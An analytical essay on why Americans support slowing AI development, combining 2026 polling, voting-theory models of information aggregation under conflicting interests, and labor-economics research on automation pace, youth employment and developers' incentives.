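A poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right, and 8% think it is too slow. The center interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. People under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

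About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half gave high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Republicans gave more importance than Democrats to growth and competition, and less to the environment.

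About 80% of respondents gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, and about 80% did so for protecting workers, so at least 60% or so must have given high importance to both. The first goal sounds like a common interest and the second like a claim by one group, though a large one. Many people therefore have both kinds of reason to want AI to slow down, and we can't tell from the poll which matters more to them. A 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on humanity.

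The gap between Democrats and Republicans may reflect different interests, different beliefs, or loyalty. President Trump opposes slowing AI. Lovett describes evidence that when people learn they disagree with their preferred candidate on an issue, they more often change their mind about the issue than about the candidate. Some Republicans may therefore be following Trump, and some Democrats opposing him, without having considered how slowing AI would affect them or the country.

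### Does self-interest predict support for regulation?

If opinions about AI followed self-interest closely, people whose jobs AI threatens should support regulation more than people who profit from AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found little sign of this in a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Support for regulating AI rose with age, education and income, but did not differ significantly by occupation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in all kinds of jobs share the same concerns. Occupational categories may instead be too broad to capture exposure to AI. Professional work, for example, includes both translators and surgeons.

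Income's role was also more complicated than its link with regulation suggests. Participants compared pairs of proposals and chose those that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was weaker among people with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs, who may expect to gain more from innovation or think AI is less dangerous. It was stronger among participants who expected AI to affect them personally and among those who considered AI risky.

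Survey questions about regulation are also a poor measure of support for slowing AI. Regulation covers privacy, misinformation, security, discrimination and the replacement of workers, all of which Gallego and Kuo include in *Preferences over AI Regulation*. An investor could want both strict privacy rules and rapid development. The results for age illustrate the problem, since older people were more supportive of regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, but younger Americans were more worried in the AP-NORC poll.

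*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) directly examines support for slowing AI, using a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. It tests trust and perceived risk as predictors and includes income and education only as controls. Income and occupation are indirect measures of what a person stands to gain or lose. Shareholding would be a more direct measure, but Lundgren and Tallberg do not include it among their predictors.

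In an experiment described in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko gave people information about how technology will affect different kinds of jobs. They argue that both self-interest and concern for society probably shape attitudes to regulation. If a warning about accountants' jobs changed only accountants' views, that would suggest self-interest. If it changed everyone's views equally, concern for others would be a more likely explanation, although some people might take it as a warning about their own jobs.

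### Why agreement in a poll does not show a common interest

Suppose 30% of a country want to slow AI because they fear for their jobs, and another 34% because they fear that AI will escape human control. A poll would find that 64% want to slow AI. If everyone then learned that AI would stay under human control, support would fall to 30%, because only the people worried about their jobs would still want to slow it.

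Even a single answer combines what a person believes with what that person stands to gain. Imagine that slowing AI is worth 100 units to everyone if AI is dangerous. If AI is safe, slowing costs an investor 30 units but benefits a truck driver by 10, because he keeps his job for longer. If r is the probability that the investor assigns to danger, she gains from slowing on average when

100r − 30(1 − r) > 0,

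which means that r must be above about 23%. The driver gains from slowing whatever he believes about the danger.

Suppose the investor and the driver both tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, and both are thinking only of themselves. We can infer from the investor's answer that she considers the danger fairly likely, but we can't infer from the driver's how likely he thinks it is. If he were thinking of the whole country instead, his answer could be as informative as hers, but the pollster would still record the same response.

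Better questions could separate some of these cases. Kendall and Matsusaka propose asking voters how they intend to vote, how they expect to benefit and how much they care about others. A poll could ask people whether slowing AI would be better for them, whether it would be better for the country, and whether they would still favor slowing AI if it proved safe. In Wolff's electorate, honest answers would show that slowing AI benefits 60% of voters and that 80% believe it serves the common good, even though 52% intend to vote against it.

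## Can voters pool what they know when each of them may turn out to lose?

The voting models so far have assumed sincere voting, in which people vote for the option their own information favors. But a single vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied, and a tie is evidence about what other people know. A voter who wants the better result should therefore vote for the option that would be better if the other votes were tied, which game theorists call strategic voting. Condorcet's conclusion can still hold under strategic voting when voters share an interest. But if each voter may turn out to lose, strategic voters can reject a policy even though nearly all of them, judging by their own information alone, would expect to gain from it.

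### What a tie reveals

Suppose everyone wants to slow AI if it is dangerous and to continue if it is safe. Each voter has a 90% chance of noticing a warning sign if AI is dangerous and a 40% chance if it is safe. If everyone votes according to what they observe, slowing gets about 90% of the vote when AI is dangerous and 40% when it is safe, so a large electorate chooses correctly in both cases. The probabilities come from an example about a housing tax in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024).

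A voter who thinks about ties would not accept this. With eleven voters, the probability that the other ten split evenly is about 0.0015 if AI is dangerous and 0.20 if it is safe, so a tie is 135 times more likely when AI is safe. Seeing a warning sign herself is 2.25 times more likely when AI is dangerous, but that only reduces the ratio to 60. She should therefore vote to continue despite the warning, unless she initially thought danger far more likely than safety.

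If everyone ignored the warnings, the vote would not reflect what voters know. But there is a better equilibrium (a set of strategies where no voter can gain by changing only their own). In a large electorate, voters who see no warning vote to continue, and those who see one vote to slow about 77% of the time. Slowing then gets about 69% of the vote if AI is dangerous and 31% if it is safe. These shares are equally far from one half, so a tie is no longer strong evidence that AI is safe.

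The economist Andrew McLennan showed in 1998 that when voters share a common interest, some equilibrium does at least as well as sincere voting. The combination of strategies that gives them the highest expected benefit must be an equilibrium, because if one voter could gain by changing her strategy, everyone would gain, and the combination would not be the best. Worse equilibria can also exist. For example, if everyone always votes to continue, no single voter can change the result.

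McLennan's argument works because whatever helps one voter helps them all. When voters' interests conflict, some may have a reason to deviate from the strategies that are best for the electorate.

### Voters who need different amounts of evidence

Some conflicts of interest don't stop voters from pooling what they know. An investor and a truck driver who fears for his job may disagree about slowing AI when the danger is low, but evidence of danger never makes one of them favor slowing it more and the other less. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1997 that when preferences differ in this way, a large election can still produce the result that would have occurred if everyone had known the facts.

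*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes an equilibrium for such an electorate in which voters at one extreme always choose one option, voters at the other extreme always choose the other, and those in between vote according to their information. If more voters are committed to one option than to the other, the voters in between can compensate.

For example, suppose 40% of voters gain from slowing either way, and the other 60% gain from it only if AI is dangerous. The warning signs are as common as before. If everyone votes sincerely, slowing gets 94% of the vote when AI is dangerous and 64% when it is safe, so it wins even when most voters would be better off continuing. Voters in the larger group can prevent this by voting strategically. If those who see a sign vote to slow only about 26% of the time, and those who don't see one vote to continue, slowing gets 54% when AI is dangerous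 and 46% when it is safe.

The larger group must know roughly how many people are committed to slowing. If the true figure were 45% and the others voted as before, slowing would get nearly 51% even if AI were safe.

### When the same news moves voters in opposite directions

Now suppose that AI will mainly replace either office workers or manual workers, and that each group wants to slow it only if its own jobs are at risk. Evidence that office jobs are at risk then increases office workers' support for slowing AI and reduces manual workers' support.

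*The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences* (Kim and Fey, 2005) studies electorates of this kind. Some voters have fixed preferences, and the rest belong to two groups that want opposite things once they know the facts. Each voter has some chance of learning the facts, and anyone may abstain. In one numerical example, 30% of voters always prefer the first option and 1% always prefer the second. The two opposed groups make up 35% and 34%, and a tenth of each is informed.

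Suppose the first option is slowing AI, the 35% group is office workers, and the 34% group is manual workers. Manual jobs are in fact at risk, although people thought this less likely beforehand. Slowing would therefore benefit 64% of the electorate. The table shows how people vote in one equilibrium, as percentages of the electorate.

| Voters | Slow | Continue | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gain from slowing | 30.0 | 0 | 0 |
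| Always gain from continuing | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Informed office workers | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Uninformed office workers | 1.6 | 0 | 29.9 |
| Informed manual workers | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Uninformed manual workers | 0 | 30.6 | 0 |
| Total | 35.0 | 35.1 | 29.9 |

Continuing leads by a tenth of a percentage point, which makes it nearly certain to win in a large enough electorate. The informed voters include slightly more office workers than manual workers, so most uninformed office workers abstain and leave the decision to a group whose majority shares their interest. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had earlier named this reason for abstaining the "swing voter's curse."

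Uninformed manual workers do better by voting than by abstaining. Their interests are opposed to those of uninformed office workers, so the worst choice for the office workers in this equilibrium, voting to continue, is the best choice for the manual workers. The manual workers' votes cancel most of the support from people who always want to slow AI, and the few informed voters decide the result.

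The same electorate also has an equilibrium in which uninformed manual workers vote to slow, uninformed office workers vote to continue, and slowing wins with 64% of the vote. Kim and Fey's result therefore shows that voting can fail, but not how often. In this example, the failure disappears if more than about 15% of voters are informed. In the worst cases Kim and Fey identify, the winning option is bad for nearly two-thirds of the electorate.

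*Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Bhattacharya, 2013) gives a more general condition for pooling information successfully. A large election pools information under any voting rule if, for any change in beliefs about the facts, a randomly chosen voter is more likely to switch toward a given option than away from it. If this condition fails, many voting rules have equilibria that very probably produce the wrong result.

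A majority on one side is not enough to meet this condition. Suppose 60% of voters are office workers who switch to slowing when the probability that AI threatens office workers' jobs passes 70%. The other 40% are manual workers who switch to continuing when the same probability passes 40%. If the probability rises from 30% to 50%, only the manual workers switch, so evidence that slowing would benefit the majority reduces support for slowing.

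Voters may not know in which direction a policy will work. A licensing law for AI might restrain the largest companies, or it might protect them from smaller competitors. Bhattacharya (2021), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections*, models policies as points on a line from left to right. In this model, large elections pool information if voters know which of two policies lies further left. If they don't know, there are three kinds of equilibrium, and only one gives the result that informed voters would choose.

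### When voters agree about some facts and disagree about others

AI could be so dangerous that slowing benefits everyone, or so safe and useful that continuing does. Between these extremes, some people would gain from slowing and others from continuing. Odora (2024), in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, studies a vote in which nobody knows which of these cases holds.

Applied to AI, danger in his model ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at first. Everyone gains from slowing when the danger is near the top of the range, and from continuing when it is near the bottom. In the middle, each voter is equally likely to gain from slowing or from continuing. Each voter sees a warning sign with probability equal to the danger, so at a danger of 0.8 about 80% of them see one.

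If everyone voted according to the signs, a tie would mean that about half of the voters had seen a sign. The danger would then be close to 0.5, in the middle of the range where interests conflict. A voter who reasons about ties would therefore ignore the sign and vote for the option that suits her own type. Odora shows that this happens in any large enough electorate, however narrow that range is.

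Suppose instead that everyone votes by type. A tie then gives no information about the danger, so voters have only their own sign to go on. Someone who sees a sign estimates the danger at 2/3 on average. If the range of disagreement covers at least a third of the scale, slowing is better for everyone only when the danger is 2/3 or more, so one sign is not enough to change the mind of a voter whose type favors continuing. Everyone keeps voting by type, and the result is a coin toss even when AI is so dangerous that slowing would benefit all of them. If the range covers less than a third, some voters follow signs that conflict with their type, but their share of the electorate approaches zero as it grows.

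Evidence of danger makes slowing more attractive to everyone in Odora's model, as it does in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's. Their result is probably more optimistic because their electorate includes people close to indifference, whom a little evidence can sway, while Odora's has only two types of voter. The outlook for a vote on AI may therefore depend on how many people have moderate stakes.

### When opposed groups coordinate

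In these models, each voter chooses a strategy alone. Deng and colleagues instead let any group coordinate, and ask when the larger of two opposed groups can reliably get the option it would choose if it knew the facts. Goodin and Spiekermann's Masses and Elites coordinate similarly, through preliminary ballots.

In one of their examples, voters see a certain sign with probability 0.75 if the first option is better for the larger group, and 0.5 if the second is. Suppose the first option is to slow AI and the second is to continue. The larger group does best if its members who don't see the sign vote to continue, and those who see it vote to slow 80% of the time. Whichever option is better for the group then gets 60% of the group's votes.

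The smaller group can put all its votes behind one option. The larger group is safe from this only if 60% of its own votes exceed half of all votes, which means it must make up more than five-sixths of the electorate. Below that size, there is no stable outcome. If the smaller group always votes to slow, the larger group responds by voting to slow less often, and the smaller group then does better by voting to continue.

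Deng and colleagues also design a procedure in which people report their group, what they observed and how common the signs are. It lowers the required majority in this example from 83% to 80%. Under mild assumptions, no procedure that treats all voters alike can lower it further.

Limits on coordination help the majority much more. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, find that even a slim majority has a stable way to get the option it would choose if informed, as long as the groups that can coordinate are small enough. This assumption fits an electorate of strangers better than one with parties, trade unions and industry associations, all of which already take positions on AI.

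### When nobody knows who will lose

A policy that would benefit most voters can also fail when voters do not reason strategically. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed this in 1991 for economic reforms whose winners cannot tell in advance that they will gain.

Suppose a proposal to slow AI would benefit 40 of 100 voters by one unit each, and they know it. Of the other 60, 20 would gain one unit and 40 would lose one, but nobody knows who. Each of the 60 has a one-third chance of gaining and a two-thirds chance of losing, so their expected result is

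⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−1) = −⅓.

All 60 vote against the proposal, so it fails 60 to 40, although it would have benefited 60 people and raised the total benefit by 20 units. If the government slowed AI anyway and everyone then learned how it affected them, 60 of the 100 would vote to keep the policy.

Each of the 60 opponents is right that slowing is a bad gamble. Pooling what they know would not help, because none of them knows anything about their own prospects that the others do not. The result also depends on the size of the stakes. If the 20 hidden winners gained three units each, every uncertain voter would expect to gain a third of a unit, and the proposal would pass unanimously.

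In this example, most voters at least choose what is best for them given what they know. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) shows that a majority can vote against a policy it would favor given the information it has.

### Why other people's support can be bad news

Zero-sum thinking is the belief that some people can gain only if others lose. Ali and colleagues show how it can arise among fully rational voters, though psychologists usually treat it as a trait.

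Their main example has three voters, Ann, Bella and Carol, who choose between two policies, which we can take to be continuing and slowing AI development. Slowing gives everyone 0. Continuing gives two of them 2 each and the third −3. Each voter is equally likely to be the loser, so each has an expected benefit from continuing of ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 3 = ⅓. If all three knew that nobody had any further information, they would vote to continue.

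Each voter now has a 10% chance of privately learning her own payoff. An informed winner votes to continue and an informed loser votes to slow. In one equilibrium, all uninformed voters vote to slow.

To see why, suppose Ann has learned nothing and the other two votes are split, with Bella voting to continue and Carol to slow. Only an informed winner votes to continue, so Bella must be one of the two winners. Carol probably knows as little as Ann, so each is about equally likely to be the other winner. Ann's chance of gaining has fallen from two-thirds to about one-half, and her expected benefit from about ⅓ to −½, so she votes to slow.

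Continuing now wins the vote only if both winners are informed, which has a probability of 1%. Yet 73% of the time none of the three voters has learned anything, and all of them would prefer to continue if they knew that no one had. The equilibrium lasts because each voter fears that anyone who supports the policy knows something she does not.

Another equilibrium avoids this. If uninformed voters vote to continue, only an informed loser votes to slow. In a tie, Ann can infer that someone else is the loser and that she will gain. Continuing then always wins. Both equilibria are consistent with the same facts and preferences, so the outcome depends on what voters assume about one another.

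### Adverse correlation

Learning that another voter will gain can raise Ann's own chance of gaining. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that continuing will benefit all three voters and a one-third chance that it will benefit only one, with each voter equally likely to be that one. Ann's chance of gaining is seven-ninths, or 78%. If she learns that Bella will gain, it becomes more likely that all three will, and Ann's chance rises to six-sevenths, or 86%.

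Bella's good news affects Ann's prospects in two ways. It suggests that the policy has many winners, but it also means that one of the winning places is taken. Ali and colleagues call a choice adversely correlated if the second effect can outweigh the first by enough to change an uninformed voter's mind. More exactly, with n voters, a choice is adversely correlated if, for at least one number k between 1 and (n − 1)/2, an uninformed voter would expect to lose from the policy when k other people have received good news and nobody has received bad news.

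The main theorem concerns electorates in which few voters have private information. If the choice is adversely correlated, there is an equilibrium in which the policy that everyone initially expected to be better almost certainly loses. Otherwise, that policy almost certainly wins in every equilibrium. A good equilibrium always exists, but under adverse correlation voters have to coordinate on it, which is difficult for millions of strangers.

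Large electorates do not remove the problem. Suppose a fraction q of voters will gain from continuing, everyone else will lose, and a few people know which group they are in. If uninformed voters all vote to slow, a tie would mean that half of the electorate had learned that they will gain. Only q − ½ of the electorate could still be winners, against 1 − q who will lose. Continuing is therefore vulnerable if each loser's loss, divided by each winner's gain, is greater than

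(q − ½)/(1 − q).

Continuing is still better on average as long as that ratio is below q/(1 − q). The table compares the two limits.

| Share who gain from continuing | Vulnerable if losses exceed gains by a factor of | Worse on average if losses exceed gains by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 67% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 75% | 1 | 3 |
| 90% | 4 | 9 |

If continuing would give 75% of people $1,000 each and cost the others $2,000 each, it would be worth $250 per person on average, but suspicious voters may still reject it. With the payoffs from the three-voter example, the better policy can lose in a large electorate even if almost two-thirds of voters know how it will affect them. Smaller losses make this outcome less likely, so a credible promise to compensate the losers could help.

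An elite can make suspicion worse. Suppose people with shares in AI companies gain from continuing whenever any worker gains. They have no reason to fear workers' support for continuing, so they vote for it even when they have no information. But workers know that shareholders take the first places among the winners, and that a tie would mean other workers had taken places too. Ali and colleagues show that a worker's prospects in a tie get worse as the elite grows.

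The theory applies equally to slowing AI if slowing is the policy whose winners are uncertain. A worker might expect a pause to protect her job, then see how strongly other professions support it and suspect that the rules will protect them instead of her.

It is less clear whether people vote this way. Ali and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which participants distrusted better-informed partners whose interests conflicted with their own, and also failed to trust partners whose interests matched theirs. If voters behave similarly, their suspicion could defeat policies even where the theory predicts that good news for others would reassure them.

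### Which news about AI moves everyone the same way?

Ali and colleagues find that a choice is never adversely correlated if voters learn only about how many people will gain. If voters instead learn only about who will gain, the choice becomes adversely correlated once the losses are large enough relative to the gains.

Their example is the American bank bailout of 2008. Opponents saw the $700 billion plan as a transfer from taxpayers to Wall Street, and the House of Representatives rejected it on September 29. The stock market then crashed, and the bill passed on October 3. Ali and colleagues suggest that the crash shifted attention from who would profit to the damage a financial collapse would do to the whole economy. The sequence fits their theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the crash frightened legislators and their constituents. Ali and colleagues also acknowledge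 research linking support for the bailout to lobbying and campaign contributions from the financial industry.

News of an AI accident that could have killed anyone makes slowing AI more attractive to everyone, including the investor and the truck driver, although the investor may need more evidence than the truck driver before she supports it. If she learns that other people support slowing because they have seen signs of danger, their support gives her a reason to support it too.

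By contrast, news about who will keep a job can divide voters. If evidence suggests that AI will replace translators but create work for electricians, an electrician who sees translators campaigning for a pause learns that they expect to benefit from it. That gives him no reason to join them and may give him a reason to vote against the pause.

Much of the news about AI concerns both shared dangers and individual losses. A system that can do most office work without supervision may be harder to control, and it also threatens particular jobs. When a neighbor supports slowing AI after reading about such a system, a voter may not know whether the neighbor fears for everyone's safety or wants to protect his own income. Senator Sanders's two arguments for slowing AI, that it endangers humanity and that its gains should go to workers, could therefore interfere with each other. The second may win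 over workers who expect to share in the gains, but it also gives everyone else a reason to discount their support as evidence of danger.

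## Do workers and AI companies gain or lose from the same pace of development?

Faster AI development changes prices, wages, employment and profits, and these changes can both help and hurt the same person. An accountant may pay less for legal advice because of AI and also lose her job to it. Which pace is better for her depends on how large each effect is and how quickly it arrives, since she can change careers more easily over ten years than over one.

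### How the gains and losses spread

When AI takes over a task, a firm can do the same work at lower cost. If competition forces the firm to cut its prices, its customers gain. Otherwise the owners keep the savings as profit or share them with the remaining employees. Workers who did the task may lose pay or their jobs, unless the lower costs create enough demand for labor elsewhere. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes the net result of these opposing effects as uncertain.

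Consumers may gain little at first. The Banque de France, the French central bank, surveyed about 7,000 firms between February and April 2026. Genre and Parpais report that the firms expected larger productivity gains from AI over the next three years and a moderate fall in employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If the firms are right, most of the early gains will go to owners and to employees who keep their jobs.

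Some policies for an automating economy would benefit both workers and owners, though very unequally. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, 2025) examines a policy with lower taxes on capital that raises workers' welfare by 0.7% and entrepreneurs' by 21.6%. Both groups therefore have a reason to vote for it.

Automation can put people's interests in conflict. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI replaces some workers and complements others. Total output grows as AI becomes more productive, but keeping the replaced workers at their old wage requires a tax on the workers AI complements. The necessary tax rate rises and then falls as AI improves. By this measure, pausing AI at an intermediate level could keep the conflict near its worst.

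### Lehr and Restrepo's case for gradual adoption

The pace at which a technology arrives can make a large difference to workers, even if the economy ends up with the same technology. If a job disappears over thirty years, many of the people who do it can stay until they retire, and young people can train for something else. Most of those workers would have to find other work at once if the job disappeared in three years.

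Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, calculate how much a government should slow the adoption of new technology for this reason. They picture the economy as a set of islands that each produce one good or service, with the same wage everywhere. Machines then learn to do the work of some islands, at a cost that falls over time. Workers on those islands can move to others, but only at a rate α, which reflects the time it takes to find a job or learn a skill. After t years, the share who have not yet moved is

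e^(−αt).

Lehr and Restrepo estimate α at 2.7% a year, using data on American workers in routine occupations such as clerical and production work. At that rate, leaving aside retirement, about 76% of workers would still be in their old line of work after ten years and 58% after twenty.

Employers on an automated island will not pay a worker more than a machine costs. If the wage was originally 1, it therefore falls to

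(1 + τ)/A,

where A is the productivity of the machines and τ is the tax rate on them. When A reaches 1.25, the wage is 0.80 without a tax and 0.88 with a tax of 10%. Workers on other islands earn less than they would without the tax, although every household receives an equal share of the revenue.

Lehr and Restrepo look for the tax on automation that maximizes the sum of everyone's welfare. This tax is higher when machines push wages down further, when displaced workers have to cut their spending more, and when fewer of them have moved to other work. It falls to zero in the long run, because by then everyone has left the automated jobs and earns more than before.

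The best tax on the automation of routine jobs after 1985 starts at 7% to 16%, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks. If they can save, the tax delays the spread of automation by four to five years. A modest tax can do this because early machines are only slightly cheaper than workers. The workers use the delay to save and find other jobs.

The table shows the estimated effects of automation on welfare, which Lehr and Restrepo measure as equivalent changes in consumption.

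| Workers who started in | Without a tax | With the best temporary tax |
|---|---|---|
| Automated jobs | Lose 1–3% | Gain up to 1% |
| Other jobs | Gain 8% | Gain 6–7% |

With the tax, both groups gain from automation, but they still disagree about how fast it should spread. Workers in other jobs lose one or two percentage points because of the tax, and they are the majority. Routine occupations made up 37.5% of American employment in 1985, and machines took over only some of those jobs. If everyone judged their own interests correctly and voted for them, most would vote against the tax, although it would increase total welfare. If they voted before knowing which jobs machines would take, they would all have the same reason to support it, because everyone in the model starts out alike.

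### Slower adoption or slower technology?

Lehr and Restrepo's argument supports a tax on using machines, but it does not show that society would benefit if inventors took longer to develop them. Suppose a machine can do for $90 what a worker does for $100. A $5 tax keeps the worker's wage at $95, and the government can return the $5 to households. A less advanced machine that costs $95 also keeps the wage at $95, but the extra $5 is spent on building and running the machine, so the government cannot return it to households.

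Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if the technology had advanced half as fast but reached the same level, total welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even without an automation tax. Most proposals for slowing AI delay the building or release of new systems, so they resemble slower technological progress more than a tax on using the technology. A company could keep replacing staff with existing systems while a ban prevented anyone from building better ones.

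The estimate covers the labor market, leaves out any danger from AI, and is based on the software and robots of past decades. Lehr and Restrepo show that slower progress can increase welfare under other conditions. This is more likely when displaced workers are much poorer than others and slow to move to other work, and when the technology makes its largest advances early. The result could therefore change if AI improves faster than earlier automation did.

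Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a stronger conclusion about adoption. Firms in their model ignore that automation lowers workers' incomes early in the transition, when those workers are least able to borrow. The market therefore automates too fast, even by a standard that gives no weight to equality. A news release by Olson (2022) says the speed should be cut in half. Beraja and Zorzi estimate a 4% welfare gain from the best policy and find that slowing automation still brings important gains when the government provides generous social insurance. But their government also slows automation by taxing it, so the result does not directly support slower research.

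Retraining can add another cost of speed. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models an economy in which AI eventually replaces a fixed share i of workers, and a parameter κ determines how quickly. Displacement starts slowly, speeds up and slows down again. At its peak, the share of workers who lose their jobs each year is

iκ/4.

If AI eventually replaces 20% of workers and κ is 0.2, job losses peak at 1% of the workforce a year. Doubling κ raises the peak to 2%, though the total number of jobs lost is the same. Retraining programs can't keep up, and some displaced workers stop looking for work permanently. Those who stay employed may earn higher wages in the long run because fewer people compete with them. Average wages could therefore look healthy even though many people have left the workforce.

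Levy Yeyati concludes that the best speed of AI adoption is lower than the speed the market produces. He also argues that better retraining raises the best speed, so a country that invests in retraining should let adoption accelerate.

His formula also suggests that a pause and a slower pace affect workers differently. If a two-year pause merely delayed the whole process by two years, the peak would stay at iκ/4. Workers would gain only if they used the two years to save or retrain, or if governments used the time to expand training programs.

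### Employment data from 2026

These models assume that automation displaces workers. The most detailed American evidence on whether AI is doing so comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which follows payroll records from the same firms from January 2021 through June 2026. The sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could perform or speed up.

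They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. So young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

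Firms cut hiring of young people more than they increased dismissals. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early patterns and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for occupations' education levels, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Fortune reported in June 2026 that economists at Google had blamed interest rates. That explanation has become less convincing because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for occupations' exposure to rate increases.

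In France, permanent hires of young people have also fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that the study found 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs.

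However, fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. If a firm with 100 employees used to lose and replace ten people each year, and now loses and replaces only six, it still employs 100 people but offers four fewer openings. This doesn't hurt its current employees, but it leaves fewer chances for people looking for their first job.

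Statistics Canada, by contrast, found little evidence that AI was to blame for a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy. AI could still have had a smaller effect on top of the general decline, and it may affect Canada later or less than the United States.

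These findings don't identify particular people who have lost out. The American data compare age groups, and people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 were mostly over 25 by June 2026. Some young people who would otherwise have worked in exposed occupations may have found less exposed jobs, perhaps at lower pay. Others may work at new firms, which the sample excludes because it covers only firms that existed in 2021. But total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2%, while employment in every older group grew.

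People who lose from faster AI development may also not realize it. A programmer whose employer replaces her with AI probably knows why she lost her job, but a graduate who gets no reply to his applications can't tell whether the reason is AI, interest rates or his résumé. If a faster pace mainly harms people like him, they could judge their own interest poorly, which would weaken them in a vote. The older workers who benefit, by contrast, may see the effects of AI every day.

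### Which workers gain from slowing AI?

Workers at risk of replacement have the clearest interest in slower adoption, although the length of the delay matters. Someone three years from retirement gains from each year of delay until she retires. A 24-year-old will face the same technology at 27 if development stops for three years. The delay helps him if he learns in time which skills to acquire, but he may also miss three years of higher wages in occupations that AI makes more productive.

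Workers who become more productive do not always gain. If AI lets one lawyer do the work of two, law firms will need as many lawyers as before only if clients buy twice as much legal work. Clients might if prices fell far enough. If they don't, an individual lawyer can benefit from AI even as the profession shrinks. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has been falling over the past two years in the United States and France, while the value the sector produces has been rising.

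Many workers also own shares in AI companies through their pensions. Suppose an accountant has $300,000 in her pension fund, with a fifth of it in AI companies, and a pause would cut the value of those shares by 20%. She would lose $12,000 on the shares. If the pause also let her keep her job for another year, and the job pays $20,000 more than her next best option, she would gain $8,000 overall. With $600,000 in her pension fund, she would lose $24,000 on the shares, and the pause would leave her $4,000 worse off. Which pace is better for her therefore depends on her shareholdings as well as her occupation.

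### Which companies gain from slowing AI?

Companies that use AI may not have a common interest in adopting it quickly, even though each can cut its costs, because workers are also customers. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that automates reduces the spending of the workers it displaces, and when N firms share a market, it bears only 1/N of the lost demand while its rivals bear the rest.

For example, suppose each of ten firms can save $100 by replacing a worker, but the wages lost with each replacement reduce sales and cost the ten firms a combined $150 in profit. Each firm bears $15 of that loss, so a firm gains $85 by replacing its own worker. If all ten do so, each saves $100 but loses $15 from each of the ten replacements, or $150 in total, and ends up $50 worse off.

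Owners and workers could then share an interest in slower automation, even though no firm would gain by slowing down alone. The strength of that shared interest depends on how much demand is lost, which is less if displaced workers soon find new jobs or if a firm sells mainly to customers abroad. Companies that develop AI may instead prefer faster automation, since they sell more when other firms automate.

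AI developers also have different interests from one another. In the preliminary paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that each developer does better by continuing development regardless of what the others do, although all would do better if everyone showed restraint. If so, developers would share an interest in a rule that binds them all, but real rules rarely affect all developers equally. The table compares how three possible rules would affect a leading company with annual revenue of $20 billion and a follower six months behind with annual revenue of $100 million.

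| Rule | Effect on the leader | Effect on the follower |
|---|---|---|
| No models more capable than the leader's current one for a year | Loses its lead after six months | Catches up |
| No training by anyone for a year | Keeps its lead | Stays six months behind |
| A $50 million safety test for each new model | Pays 0.25% of its revenue per model | Pays 50% of its revenue per model |

The leader would prefer the second or third rule to the first, and the follower would prefer the first. Both could sincerely say they support slowing AI.

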